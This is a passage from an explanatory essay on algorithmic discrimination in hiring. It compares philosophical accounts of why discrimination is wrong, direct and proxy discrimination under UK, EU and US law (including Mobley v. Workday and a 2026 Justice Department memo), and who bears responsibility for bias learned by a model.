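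### Giving people due weight

In Benjamin Eidelson's 2015 account, disrespect depends on the discriminator's state of mind but does not require hatred or a false belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, respecting someone as an equal means trying to find out what their interests are and giving those interests the same weight as anyone else's unless there is a reason not to. An employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women fails to do this, because he wrongly treats her sex as a reason to discount her interests.

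A case of Lippert-Rasmussen's shows why a false belief may not be what makes an act disrespectful. In the case, animals are our moral equals, and two scientists perform the same painful experiments on them. One believes that animals matter less than people, and the other knows that they matter just as much. The scientist with the false belief does not seem more disrespectful, which is a problem for Alexander's early account. Eidelson can say that both scientists fail to give the animals' interests due weight, and that the one who knows better may add contempt. His critics, including Lippert-Rasmussen and Thomsen, argue that the case is still a problem for his account.

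On this account the fourth employer is open to criticism, because he knows which group loses interviews and treats the loss as worth less than two days of his staff's time. If he would have replaced the model at once for denying ten men interviews, he is giving women's interests less weight than men's, however friendly he feels towards women. If he would have kept it in that case too, he may be callous towards all applicants, which is a serious fault but does not single out women.

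The second employer doesn't know about the bias, so he cannot have weighed it wrongly. But respect includes an effort to find out, and he trained a model on the choices of selectors he had never checked. Whether this shows disrespect for women again depends on how he treats everyone else. Suppose he tested the model thoroughly for mistakes that would make him miss good men, but never thought to do the same for women. Then he seems not to have taken women's interests seriously. If he tested nothing, he neglected men and women alike. One could object that this neglect is equal only on the surface if anyone familiar with the firm's history could guess who would suffer from it. The objection seems fair if he knew that history, but weaker if he had bought the model from a vendor who assured him it was safe.

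Otto Sahlgren's master's thesis at Tampere University, *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect* (2020), adapts Eidelson's theory to automated decisions. Sahlgren argues that bad design and careless use cannot explain everything that is wrong with algorithmic discrimination, because learning algorithms sort people statistically even when everyone has done their job well. His explanation also includes the harm such systems do, the demeaning message they express and the stigma they reinforce. If nobody knows about a discriminatory system, there may be no message and no added stigma, so Sahlgren accepts that secret discrimination could be morally neutral in some narrow cases. He finds this acceptable because secrecy is objectionable for other reasons, such as that it damages accountability. That may explain why the secrecy is wrong, but a woman who was denied an interview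 would probably say that she had a complaint about the rejection too.

### Whether a model's output can demean

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Hellman argues that discrimination wrongs people when it demeans them, or treats them as less worthy. Whether it does so depends on its social context. Reinhardt's *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* repeats Hellman's example from Nelson Mandela's autobiography. South African prisons under apartheid made Black prisoners wear shorts, while white and Asian prisoners wore long trousers. Shorts were practical in the heat, but in the British tradition they were boys' clothing, so the rule treated Black men as children. It would have demeaned them even if no official had thought about the symbolism, and even if some prisoners had liked the shorts.

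Reinhardt thinks this makes the account well suited to algorithms. The account does not require people to feel demeaned, which matters because they often do not know that a program has sorted them. It also does not require anyone to intend the insult, so it can apply to algorithms, which have no intentions. She has in mind cases in which several harmless-looking features combine to disadvantage a group in a way no developer planned.

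Some outputs seem demeaning in themselves. If a photo program labels pictures of Black people with the name of an animal, the label is degrading whatever its developers intended. The second employer's model is a harder case. Its output is a score, and a low score on its own isn't a statement about women. Someone who looked inside the model would find a penalty for "netball", which has no insulting meaning by convention. The written rule, however, deducts points for being a woman, and its meaning is obvious to anyone who reads it, given the long history of employers treating women as second-rate. The model may come to have a similar meaning once people learn that it reliably ranks women lower and that the firm still uses it.

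Hellman also holds that only someone with power over another person can demean them. An employer has power over applicants, so her condition makes no difference here. Reinhardt and the philosopher Sophia Moreau both reject it. Moreau points out that a male student can demean a female classmate by keeping her out of a study group.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a more basic difficulty for the account with the example of a tourist who uses a foreign word without knowing that it is a slur. If nobody is hurt and he was not careless, it is unclear that he has done anything wrong. If somebody is hurt, or he should have known, then the harm or the carelessness seems to explain the wrong, and the word's meaning adds nothing. The second employer resembles the tourist because he too is using something whose significance he does not understand.

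Reinhardt tries to explain why demeaning people is wrong by appealing to Immanuel Kant. For Kant, everyone has a duty to respect others, which forbids treating them in ways that deny their dignity. The duty concerns actions and does not require any feelings, so someone can fail to respect others without being hostile to them. This does not settle the tourist's case, because we still need to know when an action denies someone's dignity if neither the agent nor the victim understands it that way. Reinhardt leaves open who has the duty when an algorithm makes the distinction, and whether bystanders must respond. The algorithm itself can hardly owe anybody respect, so the duty most naturally falls on the employer who chose to rely on it.

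She also thinks that treatment can be demeaning regardless of how others are treated, so the shorts would have been demeaning even if the white prisoners had worn them too. This is plausible for the shorts but harder to apply to hiring. A woman who is turned down for an interview can't complain of being demeaned if the firm rejected her fairly, and we have to look at how it treated the men to find out whether it did.

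### Four accounts and four employers

The accounts give different verdicts on whether there is a wrong in addition to the lost interviews:

| Source of the further wrong | Written rule | Learned model, bias unknown | Manager's swaps | Learned model, bias known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animus or prejudice | Yes, if the author had either | Usually no | Yes, if he had either | Only if that is why the employer keeps it |
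| Aiming at the harm | Yes, unless the author copied it unread | No | Yes | No, but the employer still needs a good enough reason |
| Failing to give women due weight | Yes, unless the author copied it unread | Only if the employer took less care over women | Yes | Yes, if the employer would not accept the same loss for men |
| Demeaning women | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if he removed them as women | More likely, especially once others know |

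Most of these verdicts would change if somebody had known or wanted something different, even if the bias had the same origin. Suppose one employer inherits a written deduction that nobody has read for years, while another tries twenty models and picks the one that shortlists the fewest women. On both Arneson's and Eidelson's accounts, the employer with the learned model is worse. Hellman's account of demeaning gives the most independent weight to the form of the decision, because the written rule names women and the penalty for "netball" does not.

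## Using a protected trait and using a proxy for it

The written rule deducts points for being a woman, and the learned model deducts them for "netball". Sex is a protected trait, meaning that discrimination law forbids certain treatment based on it. "Netball" is a proxy, a feature that stands in for sex because the two are correlated. Using a protected trait against someone is normally direct discrimination and using a proxy is normally indirect, but the two are harder to tell apart than this suggests.

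### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination is worse treatment because of a protected trait. Thomsen gives three conditions for it: someone treats members of a group differently from how they treat or would treat other people; the difference disadvantages the group in some respect, such as employment; and membership of the group causes the difference in a suitable way. The "someone" can be a policy or a program. Thomsen admits that "suitable" is vague, but it at least rules out a lottery that only men happen to win.

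An employer who refuses to hire women meets all three conditions. An employer who refuses to hire anyone below average height also excludes far more women than men, but he selects by height. That is indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion disadvantages a group without adequate justification. Under the EU's Gender Equality Directive, quoted in *Algorithmic discrimination* by the barrister Aislinn Kelly-Lyth (2025), such a criterion is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Thomsen's example is a warehouse that hires only people with a forklift certificate, even though few women hold one. An employer who refuses to hire women can't use this defense, except in the rare job that requires a man.

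Many people think the law is stricter about direct discrimination because it is morally worse. Thomsen replies that the law shows only what legislators and judges believed, and he examines two reasons they might have had for believing it. Direct discrimination might be worse because it comes from a bad intention, or because it is stronger. A rule that excludes women affects every woman, while a minimum height rule affects only shorter women.

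### Four hiring systems

The philosopher Andrew Altman, whom Thomsen quotes, classifies discrimination by the state of mind behind it. Some American states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. The tests did not mention race, but Altman calls them direct discrimination because the people who devised and ran them were motivated by race.

Thomsen thinks this confuses choosing a policy with the policy itself. He imagines an "inept misogynist", an employer who wants to avoid hiring women and therefore prefers applicants who went to certain schools and have certain hobbies. The employer's ideas about who has these hobbies are badly out of date, so the policy doesn't disadvantage women. It would be odd to call this harmless policy direct discrimination, but also odd to say that nothing discriminatory happened. Thomsen concludes that the employer discriminated directly in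 choosing the policy, and that the policy itself was a failed attempt at indirect discrimination. But his own definition requires a disadvantage, so the choice was probably only attempted direct discrimination. The distinction still holds if the policy does disadvantage women, because then choosing it is direct discrimination and the policy itself is indirect discrimination.

Thomsen uses four hiring systems to answer the possible objection that discrimination is direct only when a bad intention leads the employer to use sex itself as a criterion. In all four, sex is correlated with measured job performance, and some other features, such as height, predict performance only because they are correlated with sex.

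| | Uses sex itself | Uses only proxies for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Employer wants to avoid hiring women | System 1 | System 2 |
| Employer has no such aim and does not foresee the effect | System 3 | System 4 |

If any bad intention makes discrimination direct, Systems 1 and 2 are direct. If the intention must also lead the employer to use sex itself, only System 1 is direct. Thomsen rejects both answers. He says that whether discrimination is direct depends on the features a system uses, so Systems 1 and 3 discriminate directly and Systems 2 and 4 indirectly. He concedes that System 3 is unlikely in practice, since a developer who includes sex would almost certainly see what might happen. Still, Systems 1 and 3 could be copies of the same file. If the first employer sold his system to the third, it would treat applicants exactly as before, and it would be strange if the sale turned direct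 discrimination into indirect discrimination.

The second employer is still at fault, because he discriminated directly when he picked the features. The women he rejects can complain about that choice as well as about the system. Campbell and Smith (2022) would probably apply the label "direct" differently. In *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, they propose that discrimination is direct when the decision-maker counts someone's protected trait as a reason to treat them worse. That fits the second employer well, but it is hard to apply to the third, who never thought about sex.

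On Thomsen's view, the origin of a bias does not determine which kind of discrimination it is. All four of his systems are trained models, and two of them discriminate directly. A person can also write a rule that deducts points for netball.

### How much a proxy can matter

To test whether direct discrimination is always the stronger kind, Thomsen invents two deliberately odd models. Each adds up two features that run from 0 to 1:

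- The first model's score is 100 × X1 + 2 × sex, where sex is 0 for a man and 1 for a woman.
- The second model's score is 100 × X1 + 5,000 × X3, where X3 is a proxy on which women tend to be closer to 1 and men closer to 0.

Suppose a high score counts against an applicant. In the first model, being a woman adds 2 points, the same as a rise of 0.02 in X1. If X1 is spread evenly among the men, a woman falls behind about 2 per cent of them because of her sex, so this model hardly disadvantages women. In the second model, a rise of 0.02 in X3 adds 100 points, the most that X1 can add. A woman with an X3 of 0.6 gets 1,000 more points from it than a man with 0.4, and no difference in X1 can make up for that. The second model therefore almost entirely excludes women, even though it never receives applicants' sex.

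The best reply is that Thomsen's two models aren't comparable, because they predict different outcomes. He concedes in a note that if two models predict the same outcome as accurately as possible, a proxy will not get more weight than sex would, provided both are on a suitable scale. The proxy is useful only because it carries information about sex.

In the example of the three employers, the selectors who judged the old CVs had invited 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, whether or not the women mentioned netball. A model that receives sex will therefore give every woman a chance 20 points lower than a man's, and will give no weight to netball because it adds no information. A model that receives only "netball" will predict 30 per cent for the 20 women who mention it and 41 per cent for everyone else, including the other 80 women. The gap is now 11 points and affects only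 the women who mention netball. More proxies would bring the second model closer to the first, but could not make it rely on sex more heavily than the first does.

That is a good reason to worry more about a model that receives sex than about an otherwise similar one that doesn't, but not to think a weak direct bias is worse than a strong indirect one. Using a protected trait also doesn't have to hurt anyone. Thomsen describes a diagnostic model that considers sex and ethnicity because the risk of a disease varies with them. Without these features, it would miss more sick people and lead to treatment for more healthy ones, and he doubts that using them disadvantages any group. People who think direct use is worse in itself might do better to appeal to what it expresses, since a deduction for being a woman is more openly insulting than one for netball. Thomsen accepts that direct discrimination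 may do more harm of this kind, but treats the difference as contingent.

### Direct discrimination without a bad motive

British and EU courts don't require a bad motive for direct discrimination. In the classic British case, James v Eastleigh (1990), a council let people swim free in its pool once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay when a woman of the same age did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination against men, even though the council meant to help pensioners. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that there was an "exact correspondence" between being disadvantaged by the policy and being male. It made no difference that most men were outside the affected age group.

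In the JFS case of 2009, a Jewish school in London gave priority to children who counted as Jewish under Orthodox rules, which depended on the mother's descent or conversion. The Supreme Court found direct racial discrimination, although the school was following a sincere religious belief. Lord Mance, one of the judges, said that direct discrimination can arise if the ground of the decision is inherently racial, "however worthy or benign the motive", or if the decision-maker's own reason is racial. According to Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, the case also supports treating a manager's implicit bias as direct discrimination. On this view, a manager who replaces women with men because he unconsciously rates women lower discriminates directly, even if he believes he is choosing on merit.

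A protected trait's usefulness for prediction does not justify using it either. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, even though it helps to predict claims.

An employer whose discrimination is indirect can argue that the model is accurate, and the legal scholar Philipp Hacker expects this defence to succeed often. Kelly-Lyth is more sceptical. She imagines a model that prefers applicants who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports, because such people have tended to get good reviews and quick promotion at the firm. If the managers who write the reviews favour men, the model accurately predicts the results of their bias. She thinks courts could ask the employer to explain why speaking slowly makes someone better at the job. They could also reject the defence if an equally accurate and less biased model was reasonably available.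 Even so, an employer would much rather argue about accuracy than face a rule that allows almost no justification.

### When a proxy is close enough to count as the trait

Most legal scholars have treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that this is a mistake, and that some biases in widely used systems may be direct discrimination. Lord Mance's first route is easier to apply to a model because a court can examine the criterion without looking for a state of mind. Courts have held that some criteria are inextricably linked to a protected trait. For example, rejecting a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time.

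Weerts and colleagues propose two tests for finding such criteria in a model. The first, proxy capacity, concerns how closely the feature is tied to the trait. British courts require that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the trait, though it doesn't have to disadvantage everyone with the trait. The EU's Court of Justice has been less strict. It held that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs may be direct religious discrimination because some religions require head coverings, even though the ban would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge.

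Weerts and colleagues think most of the cases fit a counterfactual test: would the criterion have applied to this person but for the trait? For example, a man of 61 would have reached pension age if he had been a woman. A strong correlation is not enough to meet this test. They illustrate this with a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 American census. Of those listed as "husband", 19,715 are men and one is a woman, which follows from the meaning of the word. All 23 people from Laos are listed as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 is a small sample, and a person's race does not determine which country they come from. A court would probably accept the first link and reject the second.

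Several features can also form a proxy together. If a school admitted only boys until a certain year, attendance alone is weak evidence of a person's sex, but attendance and being over a certain age may together show that the person is a man.

The second test, proxy use, is whether the model relies on the feature to someone's disadvantage. The feature must have a significant influence on the result, but it need not be the main cause. A photograph of a face carries information about skin colour, but a model that processes the photograph may not use that information. If the feature is simple, a tester can change only that feature and see whether the score gets worse. This is difficult when the proxy is spread across thousands of pixels, because it is hard to change only the skin colour in a photograph.

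"Netball" is a borderline case. Only women mention it in the second employer's files, so the penalty there affects only women. But men can play netball, and a larger pile of CVs would probably include some who do, so the match looks more like the one for Laos than the one for "husband". Amazon's models also marked down graduates of two women's colleges, which is a much clearer case because those graduates would not have gone there if they had not been women. If an employer used such a model and the penalty significantly influenced who got an interview, a British or EU court could well find direct discrimination, even though nobody had intended it or written it as a rule.

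The courts have not set out a clear test, and Weerts and colleagues warn that a model can discriminate directly even without such a proxy. Lord Mance's second route, through the decision-maker's own reasons, also remains available, but nobody has yet worked out how it would apply to a model.

### Intent in American law

American law gives intention a larger role. The closest US term to direct discrimination is disparate treatment, which, as Kelly-Lyth summarises it, requires either an intention to discriminate or an explicit classification by the trait. The closest term to indirect discrimination is disparate impact, which requires neither. Thomsen's four systems then come out roughly as follows:

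| | Thomsen | UK and EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1: sex, with intent | Direct | Direct | Disparate treatment |
| System 2: proxies, with intent | System indirect, choice of features direct | Direct, because of the employer's reason | Disparate treatment |
| System 3: sex, no intent | Direct | Direct | Disparate treatment, because it classifies by sex |
| System 4: proxies, no intent | Indirect | Indirect, unless a proxy is inextricably linked to sex | Disparate impact only |

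Most learned bias resembles System 4, so a legal challenge to it in the United States depends on disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of liability in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with the work, and both kept out Black workers. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that a lack of intent did not excuse procedures that operated as "built-in headwinds". In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. An employer can defend a practice as a business necessity, but still loses if the worker shows that it refused an equally effective alternative with less unequal effects.

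The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate it "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). That December the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules on discrimination in federally funded programmes.

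The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) went further on 9 June. The office, which is part of the Justice Department, wrote this memo for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent. On its reading, unequal effects matter only as evidence that the employer probably discriminated on purpose, and three conditions must hold before an employer is liable:

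- The practice has no plausible connection with the job. The memo presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and the like do have one, and an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way of serving a valid business purpose.
- The worker proves that this particular practice caused the disparity.
- The worker identifies an alternative that would serve the employer equally well, at no greater cost, with less unequal effects.

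Griggs fits this reading poorly because of the finding that Duke Power had no discriminatory intent. The memo argues that the finding was doubtful, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but the Court did not rely on it. The Court wrote that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation.

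The memo does not change the statute or bind the courts. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that it binds only the EEOC, and Crowell & Moring warn employers that workers can still sue. The EEOC has already begun to change course. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that it rescinded two nearly 40-year-old guidance documents on 30 June.

### Mobley v. Workday

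The leading American case on learned bias in hiring shows the importance of disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools and was turned down every time, once at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, pointing out gaps in his claim of intentional discrimination, but let him file again, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024).

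That July, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let his disparate impact claims go ahead but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Judge Rita Lin accepted that the software could plausibly have worked out Mobley's race and age, because his CV listed a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his graduation year, 1995. But she found no sign that Workday wanted to exclude people like him. Mobley argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but under the court's precedents, awareness of a bad effect isn't intent. The fourth employer, who keeps the biased model to save two days of reading, would escape a claim of disparate treatment for the same reason.

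The judge said Mobley could try to revive the intentional discrimination claims if he finds evidence of intent in Workday's records. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately sells a tool that rejects everyone from historically Black colleges, to employers who don't know it does this. The vendor intends to discriminate and uses a proxy to do it, as in System 2. The lawyer agreed that the employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination without knowing. The judge concluded that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be sued as the employers' agent, and she allowed Mobley to sue Workday on that basis.

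In June 2026 she refused to dismiss further claims, including one that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 also remain, but does not mention that the intentional discrimination claim was revived. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits. If true, that is a good answer to a charge of using race or age directly, but a much weaker one to a charge of using proxies, since a graduation year can be treated as a qualification and still reveal someone's age.

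The Justice Department's memo could help Workday against the race claim under Title VII. It expressly leaves age claims aside, because the Constitution does not treat age with the same suspicion as race, and it does not address the separate disability law.

### Whether liability should require intent

If American courts adopt the memo's reading, most victims of learned bias will have no case under Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel has a serious argument for accepting that result. Almost any hiring criterion disadvantages some group, so an employer who is liable for unequal effects has a reason to monitor the racial balance and adjust decisions to improve it, as New Haven did when it threw out a firefighters' exam on which white candidates had done better. Adjusting decisions by race is itself intentional discrimination. The Office also objects that the EEOC's guidelines make tests very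 burdensome to defend. They list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the method, so an employer might well find it cheaper to use a quota.

But that last complaint is a better reason to let employers justify a disparity than to require intent. An employer can be liable for unjustified disparities without having to match the racial balance of the population. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that detects when people or algorithms favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever anyone intended and whether or not they considered group membership. All three employers would fail it, because the women were as well qualified as the men. An employer who interviewed fewer women only because fewer were qualified would pass, provided the measure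 of qualifications was fair.

The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability* argues that the threat of liability has made employers examine their selection criteria more rigorously. Such scrutiny matters particularly for learned models, which can acquire a criterion that nobody at the firm has considered. In such cases, unequal effects are also poor evidence of intent. Nobody at the second employer meant to exclude women, so a court that looks for intent and reasons correctly will find none, even though the ten women lost their interviews. On a mental-state account, this may be the right verdict on the employer, but it is a weak reason to deny the women a claim, since even Arneson allows the law to forbid conduct that is not immoral.

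How many biased models would escape under the memo also depends on what counts as the "practice". If the practice is the whole model, the employer can say that screening applicants by predicted success is a rational way to hire, but if it is the penalty for "netball", it looks like the sort of arbitrary barrier that the memo still condemns. In Mobley's case the court treated the use of the screening tools as the practice. That was enough to get his claim started, but it would make the employer's defence easier under the memo.

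The memo may also discourage employers from looking for the penalty. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memo complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer who finds the penalty and then rejects an equally good model that lacks it gives a court grounds to infer intent, so a cautious lawyer might advise against testing.

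## Who can be held responsible for each kind of bias

An employer who follows a cautious lawyer's advice not to test his model can truthfully say he didn't know it was biased, while the manager who swapped ten women for ten men usually can't. So even if the women at the two firms suffer the same wrong, the people who wronged them may not deserve the same blame. This is the strongest reason for thinking that the origin of a bias matters.

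### Knowledge and control

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) traces back to Aristotle the idea that people are to blame only if they understand what they are doing and do it freely. *Who's Responsible for This?* (Washington and Kelly) treats failing either condition as an excuse, but with exceptions. In its example, Cate eats the cookies her roommate baked for a sale. If she does it because she is hungry, she is to blame. If she does it while sleepwalking, she has an excuse, because she neither knows what she is doing nor controls it. But if she took a pill that she knows makes her sleepwalk and binge, she is to blame, because she caused her own ignorance and lack of control.

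Whoever wrote the deduction for women usually has no excuse, because he knew what the line did and could have left it out. If he copied it unread from an older form, he didn't know, but he could easily have found out by reading it, which makes him more like Cate after the pill. The manager knows that he is replacing women with men. His best excuse is that he doesn't know why he is doing it, since he sincerely believes these ten men are stronger. If his boss ordered the swaps, he also has less control, and the boss shares the blame.

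Several people may be involved in building, selling or using the learned model, and each has a partial excuse. The engineer who trained it never saw the penalty for "netball". The vendor who sold it doesn't choose whom the firm interviews. The employer can't read the model's weights, and the recruiter who works through the shortlist never sees who was left off it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as more people and technical components are involved in a task.

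Still, the engineer could have compared the scores of men and women, the vendor could have told its customers what it had and hadn't tested, and the employer could have counted the invitations. Sharing a task doesn't always make each party less at fault. If the engineer and the employer each skipped a check that would have exposed the bias, either could have prevented all ten rejections.

### The responsibility gap

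Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that when a learning machine does harm, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning that no person meets the usual conditions for blame. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for what happens as long as the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. Someone who burns his house down with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

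Matthias thinks a machine that learns fits neither case. His argument has five premises:

1. As programming moves from written code to neural networks and programs that evolve by simulated selection, programmers lose control over the product and can no longer check it for errors.
2. The machine's surroundings, and not only its original program, shape what it does.
3. A machine that has to adapt to changing conditions must learn while it is in use, so it will also make mistakes while it is in use.
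4. People often can't supervise the machine, because it has more information than they do, works too fast or would cost too much to watch.
5. We can't do without such machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis.

He combines these with the moral principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not sufficiently control. In one of his examples, a lift learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

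Most of the argument doesn't apply to the second employer. Premise 1 does, since nobody wrote the penalty for "netball" and in a large model nobody could find it by reading the weights. But this model learned from old CVs before the firm used it, and it doesn't change from one applicant to the next. The firm can test it before it rejects anybody, so premises 2 and 3 fail. Premise 4 holds only in its economic form, because people can read 200 CVs but it takes them time. An employer who gives up supervision to save money has chosen his lack of control, as Cate did. Premise 5 is plausible for Matthias's example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist, but much less plausible for hiring, since firms hired people before they had models.

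A model that keeps learning from recruiters' choices would be closer to what Matthias describes, though somebody would have chosen that design too. He concedes in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly warning of their dangers. He treats this as separate from responsibility for the executive's wait, but for a biased model, the manufacturer's responsibility may be most of what we want to know.

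Matthias also argues that statistical knowledge doesn't help to settle responsibility. Even if we knew that 97 per cent of lifts ran within 1 per cent of their best performance, this would not guarantee that a given lift makes no error. That is reasonable when the complaint is about a single wait, but a bias is itself a statistical fact. The employer may be unable to predict which women the model will turn down, but he can find out that it invites fewer women than men, which is what the women are complaining about.

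### Negligence, recklessness and repair

The usual reply to Matthias is that people can be at fault for a harm they didn't predict in detail. Stinson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person isn't aware of the risk but should be. An engineer who suspects that the old selectors preferred men, and trains a model on their decisions anyway without checking the result, is reckless. If he never considers the possibility, he is probably negligent. The fourth employer, who keeps the model after an auditor has told him what it does, is worse than reckless, since he knows the women will lose interviews.

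Stinson's example of negligence is a 2016 paper in which Wu and Zhang trained a model to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. Plenty of information was available about discrimination in criminal justice and what was wrong with Francis Galton's similar project in the nineteenth century, so she thinks they should have realised that their study could do harm. She is less sure about the Toronto school boards that sorted pupils by surname, because it is hard to say whether they should have foreseen the result.

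Under this reply, an employer who uses a model carelessly is still less to blame than a manager who deliberately rejects women, because negligence is normally a lesser fault than doing wrong on purpose. But the difference comes from what the two people knew and wanted, so a careless manager who never compares his choices with the applicants' qualifications may be no worse than the careless employer.

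Some harms will also be nobody's fault. Suppose a firm tests its model for every difference it can reasonably think of, and the model still marks down people who have cared for a sick relative, because they tend to arrange their CVs by skill rather than date. If nobody could have been expected to look for this, blaming the firm would be unfair. The firm may still owe these applicants something. Lima and colleagues distinguish blame from answerability, which is a duty to justify a decision, and from liability, which is a duty to compensate. The law already makes some people liable for harm that was not their fault, for instance under strict liability.

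The philosopher Robin Zheng defends a similar position about bias in people. *Responsibility for implicit bias* (Holroyd, Scaife and Stafford, 2017) reports her view that the victim is owed compensation, apology and redress whether or not anyone is to blame, because we should put right the harm we cause. The paper points out that Zheng's supporters need to explain what an apology amounts to if it admits no fault. Compensation is easier to explain. The firm made the decision and controls the interviews, so it can offer an interview to each person it wrongly turned down.

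That may not satisfy applicants who want somebody to resent, but sometimes nobody deserves resentment. Matthias mentions a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the long delay in radio signals. Nobody is at fault, and the public bears the loss. If a firm refuses to make up for an innocent mistake in its model, the applicants bear the loss, even though the firm chose the model and benefits from it.

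### Whether anyone can still plead ignorance

Negligence depends on what a person should have known, and that changes over time. Washington and Kelly imagine two hiring committee members who sincerely believe in racial equality but have racial biases they don't know about. Each helps produce an all-white interview list from a pool that includes equally qualified applicants of other races. One member is from 1980, when, according to Washington and Kelly, nobody had yet done the research on such biases. The other is from 2014 and has vaguely heard of the research but never looked into it. Washington and Kelly hold the member from 2014 considerably more responsible, because he could and should have found out.

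They compare him to a doctor who hasn't kept up with a new procedure and whose patient dies as a result. Unlike most people, a doctor has a duty to know about the procedure. So ignorance is a poor excuse when the information is available and learning it is part of the person's job.

By this test, people who train hiring models on past human decisions have had little excuse for years. The St George's findings appeared in the British Medical Journal in 1988. In 2016 the White House warned that careless use of big data could "perpetuate, exacerbate or mask harmful discrimination" (quoted in *Locked Out by Big Data*, 2020). Testimony published by the EEOC warned that data mining could reproduce institutional discrimination in hiring. Also in 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.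 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits that dispute with jumpstarting research on algorithmic fairness. Amazon's failed recruiting tool became public knowledge in 2018. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) says the question is no longer whether algorithms can discriminate, "but what to do about ...".

An engineer can learn from this that a model trained on selectors' choices may well have picked up their preferences. That is enough reason to test his own model, even though none of this shows that it penalises netball. A company that sells hiring software, such as Workday, can hardly claim never to have heard of the risk. The owner of a small shop who buys a screening tool has a better excuse, particularly if the vendor assured him that it was fair, because he has less expertise and less power to demand an inspection.

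Holroyd (2015), in *Implicit bias, awareness and imperfect cognitions*, rejects Washington and Kelly's view that responsibility depends partly on the information available in a person's surroundings. According to Holroyd and colleagues, people can also learn that they discriminate by looking at patterns in their own behaviour, and victims were describing those patterns long before psychologists studied them. If this is right, even an employer in 1980 had less of an excuse, because he could have counted how many men and women he interviewed. Ignorance remains an excuse for longer with traits that firms don't record. An employer who has no information about applicants' disabilities can't simply count, and needs another way to test for bias.

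### Implicit bias in people and models

A manager who unconsciously rates women lower has an excuse much like the one people offer for a learned model. Implicit biases are automatic associations that people may be unaware of, find hard to control and might reject on reflection. Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that such a bias can have the same structure as one in a machine-learning model.

She describes a program that uses people's ages to classify them as good or bad with computers. The program stores examples of people whose age and skill are known. Given a new person, it finds, say, the five stored people closest in age and assigns the label most of them have. If four of the five people closest in age to a 70-year-old woman were bad with computers, the program labels her bad with computers too. It only compares ages and counts labels. The stereotype comes from how the examples are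 distributed, not from a rule that old people are bad with computers.

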